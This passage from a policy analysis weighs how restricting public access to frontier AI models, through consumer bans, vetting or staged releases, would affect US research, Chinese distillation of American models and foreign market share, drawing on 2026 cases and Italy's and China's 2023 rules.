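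Two other proposals would tie internal use to public use. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would let a developer use a model to build its successor only after the public has had it for at least 90 days. Brinton would let laboratories use only publicly released models for their own research. Both proposals are meant to let outsiders see what the laboratories have. Under either rule, a government that kept a new model from the public would also limit research, because the developer's own researchers would have to keep working with the old one.

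## Foreign rivals: copying, competition and lost markets

Withholding American models should slow foreign rivals that copy them. But customers who can't buy an American model may buy a Chinese one, which would give those rivals more money and experience.

A ban on consumer sales would probably do little to stop copying, because Chinese developers also reach American models through business accounts. Selling only to vetted customers would protect a model better while the vetting lasted. Losing foreign customers would hurt the American lead more slowly than copying would, but rivals could keep gaining from those customers for years.

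### How far behind China is

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 was American. Up to late 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

The best Chinese models seem to have narrowed their performance gap with the best American ones in 2026. The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In early October it put the gap at about 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

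A percentage like this is hard to convert into time, so the table gives estimates in months. The April figure comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). The hacking estimate comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). Both figures for Kimi K3, the flagship model of the Beijing company Moonshot AI, come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The last estimate is Mozilla's, from *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model itself, so anyone with enough hardware can run it.

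| Date in 2026 | Measure | Chinese models tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Government suite of benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| July | Hacking tests | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| July | Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| July | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| September | Mozilla's comparison | Open-weight models | 4 |

The two estimates for Kimi K3 differ because the Artificial Analysis index gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, both of which Kimi K3 handles well, while Epoch AI's index accounts for how hard each test is. On advanced mathematics, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, an OpenAI model seven months older.

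Kimi K3's hacking results were also much weaker than its coding results. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This contradicts a late-June Axios report that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with American ones.

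All the estimates in the table measure how long ago American developers had a model as good as today's best Chinese one. Catching up with today's best American model could take longer. scaling01 projected that Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April, around the end of 2026, eight to nine months later. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that the gap could grow to nine months as American controls on chips and copying tightened.

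Limits on release can also make the US lead look smaller than it is, because outsiders can test only what companies release. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models in July because of the uncertain legal situation. Brinton's comparison put Anthropic's internal models about 5 points ahead of its public ones. Epoch AI equates 8 points on its own index with about four months. If the two scales are similar, unreleased models add about two and a half months to the lead, though Chinese developers may have unreleased models too.

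### Copying from the outside

Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions by training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. With full access to the teacher, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. Training minimises

−Σ p(w) log q(w),

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w and q(w) is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "rises" a probability of 70 per cent, "climbs" 20 per cent and "falls" 10 per cent. The teacher's owner can pass on all three figures with one example. An outsider usually sees only the word the teacher chose, and needs many answers to learn the rest.

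Outsiders therefore collect finished answers and use them as worked examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a 2024 project that Reuters found in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. The resulting 10,750 examples were used to further train an Alibaba model. Developers can also ask a stronger model to grade their own model's attempts. Distillation can't reproduce all of the teacher's abilities, and the student still needs a lot of compute.

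Public access makes copying easier because anyone can open an account, and a copier can spread its requests over thousands of them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting answers from Claude in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fake accounts, according to Just Security. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a month or two.

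Copying is also cheap. If each exchange used 5,000 tokens at $25 per million tokens (both figures are invented for illustration), 16 million exchanges would cost $2 million. MiniMax alone spent more than $300 million in the first nine months of 2025.

### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

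SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the ways the agencies say the companies reached the models. They used unofficial resellers that offer access at a fraction of the official price, and StepFun ran pools of premium subscriptions through employees' accounts. Other requests went through cloud providers and services that combine many companies' models, which removed identifying details. MiniMax switched to copying a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

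Some of the dates complicate the accusations. The agencies linked DeepSeek's campaign to its V3 and R1 models, but several of the American models on their list, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, came out later, so their answers could have helped only later DeepSeek versions. The agencies also said that Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 37 days before Kimi K3 appeared, and the June order kept Fable 5 offline for at least two weeks of that time. Training a model of Kimi K3's size takes months, so Fable 5's answers could have shaped only the final stage.

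The agencies wrote that the copying took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", wording that does not accuse Beijing of directing it. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

China's main reply is that distillation is a standard technique. Chinese officials made this case to the US Commerce Department at talks in Chengdu in July, a US official told Reuters. They were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing concrete. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique.

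This reply is partly right, and the agencies agree that distillation itself is ordinary. They object to false accounts, evasion of regional bans and breaches of the sellers' terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict using their models' outputs to build competing ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that some American companies also build products on Chinese open models. But the Chinese developers published those models for others to use.

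### How much copying explains

The US official who described the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said distillation was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Chinese AI companies keep up with far fewer chips. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Analysts quoted in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) attribute the Chinese companies' ability to keep up to efficiency as well as distillation.

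The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support for the copying allegations. This evidence isn't strong, because a model trained mainly for popular coding tests would show the same pattern. scaling01 found that Chinese models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American ones since autumn 2025. Distillation is one possible explanation, but it is also easier to repeat an advance than to make it first.

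The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers lead Chinese developers by four to eight months, and that Chinese developers would need about a year to close the gap if American progress stopped. If Chinese developers now advance as fast as American ones, these estimates imply that they would progress at roughly one-third to two-thirds of their present speed without new American models and ideas. Those models and ideas would then account for the other one-third to two-thirds of Chinese progress. That share is an upper limit for distillation, because it includes algorithms that Chinese researchers learn from papers or steal.

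### What withholding a model would protect

A limit on deployment slows rivals only to the extent that their progress depends on copying and the limit prevents that copying. The table uses the product of these two shares to show how many days a year the limit would add to the American lead if American progress didn't change.

| Share of rivals' progress that comes from copying | Limit stops 10% of copying | Limit stops 50% | Limit stops 90% |
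|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 days | 18 days | 33 days |
| 30% | 11 days | 55 days | 99 days |
| 50% | 18 days | 91 days | 164 days |

By the lower estimate from the drug industry, losing a fifth of sales would set American developers back by a little over half a month of progress a year. If 30 per cent of rivals' progress came from copying, a consumer ban would have to stop about a sixth of that copying to make up for the lost progress.

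A consumer ban would probably stop less than that. It would end the pooling of personal subscriptions, the cheapest source because subscribers pay a flat rate. But copiers could pay business prices instead, and the agencies found that operators switched automatically to another route when a company blocked one. If a few million dollars buys enough answers, a higher price won't deter a company that spends hundreds of millions on research.

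Selling only to a short list of vetted customers would protect a model much better but bring in much less revenue. Copiers would need a listed customer to resell access or break its contract, and developers could watch a hundred customers far more closely than millions. Older models, published research and the model's own files would still be exposed. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies' security is far too weak to keep out a determined government. It suggests that slowing down while improving security might give the United States a larger lead once AI becomes much more capable, because racing ahead could give China better models to steal.

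Developers can also make copying harder without restricting public access. They already hide most of a model's reasoning, which is more useful for training than its final answer. According to the agencies, DeepSeek tried to get around this by prompting models to narrate their reasoning step by step. The agencies advised companies to give suspected copiers slightly worse answers without telling them. The Next Web objects that some of those suspects will be ordinary customers, who would have no way to know their answers were worse.

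### Where the customers went

The US government gave Chinese developers a good opportunity when it restricted American models in June 2026. Shen's *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (2026) reports that on 22 June, while Fable 5 was offline, Zhipu's founder told Elon Musk that China would match it within the year. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had just ranked second in the world. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a ranking based on users' votes and cost 40 per cent less.

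Use of Chinese models was already rising. Axios reported in late June that it had surged in the preceding weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, as customers tried to cut costs. Use remained high in the 30 days to 7 October, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, with about 85 trillion tokens. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third with about 55 trillion, China Daily reported, and models from Tencent and Xiaomi were also in the top ten.

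These figures don't show that the June restrictions drove customers away. Some users who tried a Chinese model may have kept using it out of habit, as many of Allcott's participants did with Bing. But DeepSeek didn't release its leading model until September, after the restrictions had eased, so price and novelty probably mattered more.

OpenRouter is also a small part of the market, and its users can switch models more easily than most. Google alone was processing about 480 trillion tokens a month in May 2025. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 per cent in the quarter after the June order, so any loss of customers was too small to stop its growth.

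Chinese companies may also be unable to serve everyone who wants to switch. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions in July because it was short of compute, according to UDLAP, a Mexican university that monitors the rivalry. Publishing a model gets around this shortage because companies elsewhere can run it on their own chips, but Moonshot then earns little or nothing from much of that use.

### Leapfrogging in public

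Research on competition partly supports Aaron Levie's argument that laboratories advance by leapfrogging one another. In 2005 the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared British companies' patents with the competition in their industries between 1973 and 1994. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Companies with closely matched rivals innovated more because a better product let them escape the competition, while companies far behind had less reason to try. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closely matched, so competition probably pushes them forward.

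Public launches may affect the timing of releases more than the models themselves. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. A frontier model takes longer than four weeks to build, so each launch could have sped up only the last stages of the next.

Levie's argument also concerns releases in general. If a government banned only consumer sales, laboratories would still compete for business customers, who supply most of Anthropic's revenue, and would still race to build models that speed up their own research. A long delay for every customer would do much more to weaken the incentive to build better models.

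US rules would not affect competition among Chinese developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot each produced one of the strongest Chinese models between April and July 2026.

### Governments that want their own models

The June order gave foreign governments a reason to distrust American AI, because Anthropic switched off two models for everyone within a day of a letter from Washington. A hospital or ministry that depended on the models would have had no say. RANE, a risk-analysis company, warned in June that limits on release and export could help Chinese rivals develop competing models and sell them abroad.

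Few countries can afford to train a frontier model, but many can run one that someone else has published. An open-weight model on a government's own computers will keep working whatever Washington or Beijing decides. Even a model months behind the frontier can be good enough for translation, tax forms or customer service. Restricting American models therefore seems more likely to send other governments to Chinese open models than to produce many new frontier developers.

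*Two Loops* (2026), by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid use throughout the economy, while the leading American laboratories concentrate on expensive frontier models. Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA argues that closing off access would persuade authoritarian states to build frontier AI without American input. She thinks China will reach advanced AI within a few years anyway, and that compute will very likely determine who leads.

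### Months and years

Copying produces results within months. If the agencies are right, MiniMax took a day to start copying a new model, and Moonshot took at most five weeks to use one. A 60-day vetting period would therefore delay copying when a model is newest, but it would extend the lead by at most 60 days. That gain would not grow with later models, because each would be delayed by the same 60 days. A permanent block would help for longer, but less each year as Chinese developers learned to train new models on the output of their own best ones.

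Lost markets take longer to matter, and the same amount of revenue makes more difference to a smaller rival. Suppose, with invented figures, that American developers sell $100 billion of AI a year and Chinese developers sell $5 billion, and that $5 billion of sales then moves from the American developers to the Chinese ones. American sales fall by 5 per cent and Chinese sales double. If progress responds to sales with the drug industry's lower elasticity of 0.25, American progress slows by about 1 per cent, or five days a year, while Chinese progress speeds up by 19 per cent, or more than two months a year.

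This example probably overstates the danger for now, because Chinese developers can't easily turn money into chips, and Washington announced further limits on chip sales to China in mid-November. But if Chinese factories catch up, foreign sales could pay for much more research. By then many customers may be hard to win back, because a company that has adapted a Chinese model to its own data and trained its staff to use it would have to start again with a new supplier. The home-market effect works in the same direction, because a developer with more demand at home tends to export more.

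## AI systems that were withheld, delayed or never sold to consumers

Italy and China restricted chatbots in 2023, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government kept several frontier models from the public for weeks or months. Each case is a rough natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one thing and people can compare outcomes with and without the change.

None of these restrictions visibly slowed frontier progress. But most lasted only a few weeks, too short a time to detect a slowdown as small as the one estimated for a consumer ban, about half a month a year. Comparisons between companies are better evidence. Anthropic reached the frontier with few consumers, while Meta fell behind it in 2025 despite having a billion.

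### Anthropic's first Mythos model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, judged the restriction reasonable because the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), Amazon's cloud business offered the model only to organisations on a list, and Anthropic gave priority to companies that run critical internet services and to open-source maintainers. Everyone else could still buy Anthropic's older models.

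The public waited 63 days, until 9 June, for a comparable model, Fable 5. According to the earlier model's system card, Anthropic's staff began using it on 24 February, 15 weeks before Fable 5's release.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter, which included all 63 days that it withheld Mythos Preview. But the company was so short of chips that it had begun rationing its existing subscribers in late March. It would have struggled to serve a larger model to everybody, so it may have lost almost nothing by withholding this one, whereas a developer with spare chips would lose more.

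Anthropic also kept improving the model. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists three later versions, and access was still limited to vetted organisations when the second, Mythos 5.1, came out. The public still helps to pay for Mythos through sales of Fable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

### The order of 12 June

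The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after the models came out. The government had learned of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for all customers that evening. Its other models stayed on sale, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

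The shutdown ended in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The direct loss of revenue was probably small. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day. If customers would have spent 10 per cent more with the new models available, 18 days without them cost about $230 million, or 2 per cent of the quarter's revenue. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by more than twice as much, $600 million, in the following quarter.

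The shutdown's timing also limited the damage. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reports that subscribers were to get the model at no extra cost until 22 June and pay for extra usage after that. More than half of the shutdown therefore fell in a period when subscribers would not have paid more. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic gave subscribers another free week, so they began paying extra on 8 July instead of 23 June. This 15-day delay is a small example of Dean Ball's argument that a developer has only a short time to earn back a model's cost.

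Anthropic warns in its prospectus that measures similar to the order could cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company does not attribute any particular loss to the order. Its warning of material revenue losses refers to events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

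The safeguards on Fable 5 had longer-lasting drawbacks. In the two weeks after the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had already decided at launch to store customers' Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, and it admitted that this had "real costs for us with customers". Mowshowitz lists this storage rule among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter. Businesses that left over either problem would have stayed away long after the 18 days, and nobody can separate their departures from those caused by the order itself.

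During the ban, the forecasting company FutureSearch put the worst-case date for Anthropic's share sale at April 2028 and its pessimistic estimate of the company's value at about $627 billion. After the ban ended, it moved the worst-case date into 2027 and raised the pessimistic value to about $720 billion, with a middle estimate near $1.1 trillion. It still expected some risk to remain, because the government had shown that it could impose such a ban again. Anthropic sold its shares in November at a value of about $1.5 trillion, well above all of these estimates.

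### Foreign employees

The order also covered Anthropic staff who were not citizens (Fortune, 2026), so it was the only restriction of 2026 in which the government directly limited a laboratory's research.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of Anthropic's research staff are foreign nationals and that the new model lets a researcher work 20 per cent faster. Barring the foreign staff from the model for 18 days would then set the company's research back by less than two days, but a year-long bar would set it back by about 36 days, more than twice the estimated effect of losing a fifth of all sales. The part of the order that least affected the public could therefore have done the most damage to American research if it had lasted.

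This estimate leaves out people who might have resigned or turned down jobs. It also assumes teams could not rearrange their work, for example by giving tasks that needed the new model to American colleagues. Anthropic has not published how it handled the order internally.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A company with such checks could keep serving its American customers under a similar order, so the order would cost it much less. The checks would also make a long ban on foreign staff easier to enforce.

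### GPT-5.6 and later releases

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that two weeks after the order against Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. OpenAI could still sell its earlier models to everyone. It was still private and did not have to publish quarterly accounts, so outsiders can't measure what the staged release cost.

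OpenAI's later releases give a rough check on whether the restriction slowed its research. Mowshowitz counts Astra, an impressive new model from OpenAI, among the reasons Anthropic struggled in the third quarter, so OpenAI had a stronger model on the market within about three months of the request. This suggests that the company neither cancelled its next model nor held it back for long. The staged release could still have slowed research, since OpenAI must have begun work on Astra long before June.

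Anthropic also kept releasing models. Opus 4.8 was its newest Opus model at the end of June, and customers were complaining about Opus 5 during the third quarter. The company had promised the government early access to important new models, help from its technical staff and a large amount of compute for testing. These promises could slow later releases. They also take some chips and people away from research, but Anthropic has not said how many.

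An analyst told Fortune (2026) in mid-June that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of a similar order. The government's request came so soon afterwards that nobody can tell whether OpenAI would have held back without it. Investors and companies may also have adjusted to the restrictions over the summer. A second surprise order would probably cause less alarm than the first, but repeated orders could do more harm than any single one.

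### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The pause will last until the filters that detect misuse meet the company's standard. It does not affect models already on sale.

Some coverage conflated three separate delays at Anthropic. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, while *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they apply to training the next generation. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing. Of the three, only the release delay limits public deployment, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes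 it.

Anthropic's research may slow because the company is moving staff to safety and security work. Amodei said it had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams. It is now moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. If Anthropic's models improve more slowly in 2027, these transfers will explain the slowdown at least as well as the pause in releases. The company's planned 14-day waiting period before using new models in research will make the cause even harder to identify.

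Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have been buying because of rumours that weekend, also reported by Nolan, of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption, which Anthropic had not confirmed and some experts dismissed. They may also have worried less about accidents and new laws after the announcement. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors see no cost in restraint. A share price can also rise even if a company's research slows, because it measures what investors expect that one company to earn.

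In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead to follow its mission. This supports the view that holding back models costs money. It is weaker evidence that doing so slows research, because a company can lose customers to a competitor while having better models that it hasn't released.

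### Faster progress since the summer

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. The restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 began in June. Someone who wants to limit deployment could point out that frontier progress sped up just after the government tried limiting it.

The coincidence is weak evidence because the restrictions were far too short to have a measurable effect. If a consumer ban slows progress by half a month a year, 18 days of it would delay progress by less than one day. That delay would be undetectable whether progress had sped up by 1 per cent or doubled.

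Models that appeared in the summer were also mostly the result of earlier work, because developers had chosen the designs, bought the chips and started much of the training before the government acted. If the June restrictions affected research budgets, the effect would appear later, perhaps in models released in 2027.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives the cause as AI's growing ability to help build its successors. That ability depends on internal deployment, which the June order limited only for foreign staff. His explanation is consistent with laboratories advancing without consumer deployment, but it would be equally consistent with consumers' money having paid for the chips those models run on.

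Fast progress may also lead to restrictions. Governments restrict models whose capabilities worry them, so restrictions will tend to arrive when progress is fast, even if they slow it down. Finally, Amodei was arguing for slower development, and an account of alarming speed helps that argument. He may still be right, but measurements of progress before and after June would be better evidence than a chief executive's impression.

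### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. It also cited a fault that had exposed some users' details. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training.

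People in Italy could still use Bing's chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. Developers could still build on OpenAI's programming interface, and one Italian soon used it to make a substitute called PizzaGPT. The restriction was therefore close to a ban on one consumer product that left business access open.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University, used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to measure how much programmers relied on it. In a 2023 working paper, they compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. The comparison assumes that, without the ban, output in Italy would have changed as it did in the other countries. Italian users' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered.

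Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a marked rise in Italian searches for tools that bypass internet blocks, and in the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They concluded that people quickly got around the ban but lost work time doing so. That lost time explains the temporary drop in output better than the loss of ChatGPT itself, since output recovered weeks before the ban ended.

In a later analysis of daily data on more than 36,000 users, they found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks. Beginners may have been wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes, which were common in early 2023. The difference between the two results suggests that the size of the original 50 per cent drop depended heavily on the sample and the measure, so the figure shouldn't be quoted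 alone.

The Italian case provides almost no evidence about how bans affect frontier developers, because Italy had none. OpenAI lost a small market for a month and released no worse models as a result. The case is more relevant to other research in a country that imposes a ban. Students, independent programmers and scientists often use personal accounts, so a consumer ban would affect their work even if it exempted laboratories. Programmers depend on AI far more than they did in 2023, so a similar ban now would disrupt their work more. Many would presumably use a workaround, which would make the ban less harmful but also less effective.

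### China's rules of 2023

China has come closer than any other leading AI country to limiting deployment while leaving development alone. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China but exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

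The exemption was a deliberate change from a draft published in April 2023, which would also have covered the research and development of products meant for the public. The draft would have required developers to ensure that their training material was true and accurate, which nobody can do for text collected from the whole internet. The final version calls for developers to take effective steps to improve their data.

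China requires developers of public AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. This delayed some products. Baidu, the search company, demonstrated its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after the government approved it. Developers also had to test whether their chatbots refused politically sensitive questions, and technical guidance from 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

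Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones while the Chinese government controlled which AI systems the public could use. On a public ranking based on users' votes, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3 per cent in January 2024 and by 1.7 per cent in February 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index.

But the rules hardly limited how many people used AI. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered about 300 services. In mid-2025 an official survey body counted 515 million users of generative AI in China, more than the population of the United States. China delayed its chatbots by about five months and controlled what they could say, but then made them available to most of the public, so its developers still had consumers.

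China's progress also has other explanations. Its developers learned from American models, both legitimately and, according to American agencies, by copying them on a large scale. The leading American chatbots were not officially available in China, which protected Chinese companies from their strongest competitors, though American limits on chip sales worked against Chinese companies. China was also catching up, so its success doesn't show that a country in the lead could stay there under the same rules.

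### Companies with few consumers, and one with billions

If frontier research needs consumers, companies without them should fall behind. Four companies make a useful comparison.

| Company | Consumers | Position in frontier research |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, before January 2025 | Few | About four months behind OpenAI in reasoning |
| Safe Superintelligence, to late 2025 | None | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2026 | About a seventh of ChatGPT's American audience | At the frontier |
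| Meta, 2025 | A billion monthly users of its AI assistant | Behind |

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought about 10,000 advanced chips before American export controls began. High-Flyer paid for the research, so DeepSeek needed neither consumers nor outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the company was short of chips, not money, and would concentrate on research instead of consumer apps. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

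A week after R1 came out, DeepSeek's new app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have gained on the Americans since then, as it should have if consumers speed up research. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. The two measures are too different to show that DeepSeek slowed down, and it was also struggling to get chips.

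Safe Superintelligence is the purest test of this idea because it planned to build an extremely capable system before selling anything. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued in a November 2025 interview that its research budget was closer to its competitors' than fundraising totals suggested, because competitors spent much of their money on serving customers and building products. But the $3 billion it had raised by then would have paid for only about four weeks of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026. The company had not yet released a model at the time of the interview, so outsiders could not tell whether such research succeeds.

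Anthropic is the best example of a company that delayed its consumer release and still reached the frontier. According to a 2024 profile in Time magazine, it had finished training an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and held it back partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the consumer market. Anthropic did not open Claude to the general public until 2023. Less than a year later, in March 2024, its Claude 3 Opus became the first model to overtake GPT-4 in a public ranking based on users' votes. Because of the delay, Anthropic seems to have lost its chance to have the most popular chatbot, and its audience is still far smaller than OpenAI's.

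Business customers made up for the missing consumers. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that more than 1,000 of Anthropic's customers had contracts worth over $1 million a year, and that existing customers were increasing their spending by at least 40 per cent a year. At that rate, Anthropic could grow quickly without new customers.

Meta's experience shows that having many consumers is not enough to ensure frontier AI progress. More than three billion people used its apps every day in 2025, and its AI assistant reached a billion monthly users that May. Meta also made $62 billion in profit in 2024 and owned one of the world's largest collections of AI chips. Yet its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and it postponed the largest of them. In June, Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hired that company's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and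 a few of his colleagues to help rebuild its AI research.

Meta had the users, money and compute, so its trouble probably came from its researchers, management or technical choices. Its users may also have been less useful than one would expect from their number, because they met the assistant inside WhatsApp and Instagram, where people are more likely to ask for a birthday message than to spend hours correcting a programming agent. A billion such users may teach a developer less than the 11,900 large customers that provided most of Anthropic's revenue.

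Four companies are too few to settle the question, and a different selection would show a less consistent pattern. OpenAI and Google are at the frontier and have enormous consumer audiences. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in 2024, but most paid nothing. That August its founders left for Google, and the company said it would rely more on other developers' models. Companies that avoided the consumer market and failed are also harder to notice, because many closed or were sold before becoming well known.

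The biggest problem with these examples is that all the companies worked in a world that already had consumer AI. Google and Amazon agreed to invest in Anthropic in 2023, soon after ChatGPT had shown how large the market might be. DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's published research and, by its own account, from web pages that contained text generated by OpenAI's models. Safe Superintelligence raised money from investors who had watched OpenAI, its founder's former company, become one of the most valuable companies in the world. Each of them could skip consumer products partly because OpenAI had released one. A national limit would apply to every developer in the country at once, and no country at the frontier has kept chatbots from its public for longer than a few months.

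## What this means for rules on deployment

How much a deployment limit slows the frontier depends on which customers it removes, how long it lasts, and whether rivals face it too. A ban on companion chatbots for minors would slow American developers by less than a day of progress a year. A 30-day wait before every general release would probably slow progress by between a day and a few weeks a year. Closing the consumer market while still allowing sales to businesses could slow it by between three weeks and two and a half months a year, although the chips freed from serving consumers would mask some of the slowdown at first.

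These estimates assume, as the drug studies suggest, that losing 1 per cent of expected sales slows innovation by 0.25 to 1 per cent. All three rules would let developers keep using their best models for research, so the rules would do little about dangers that arise inside a laboratory.

### A ban on companion chatbots for minors

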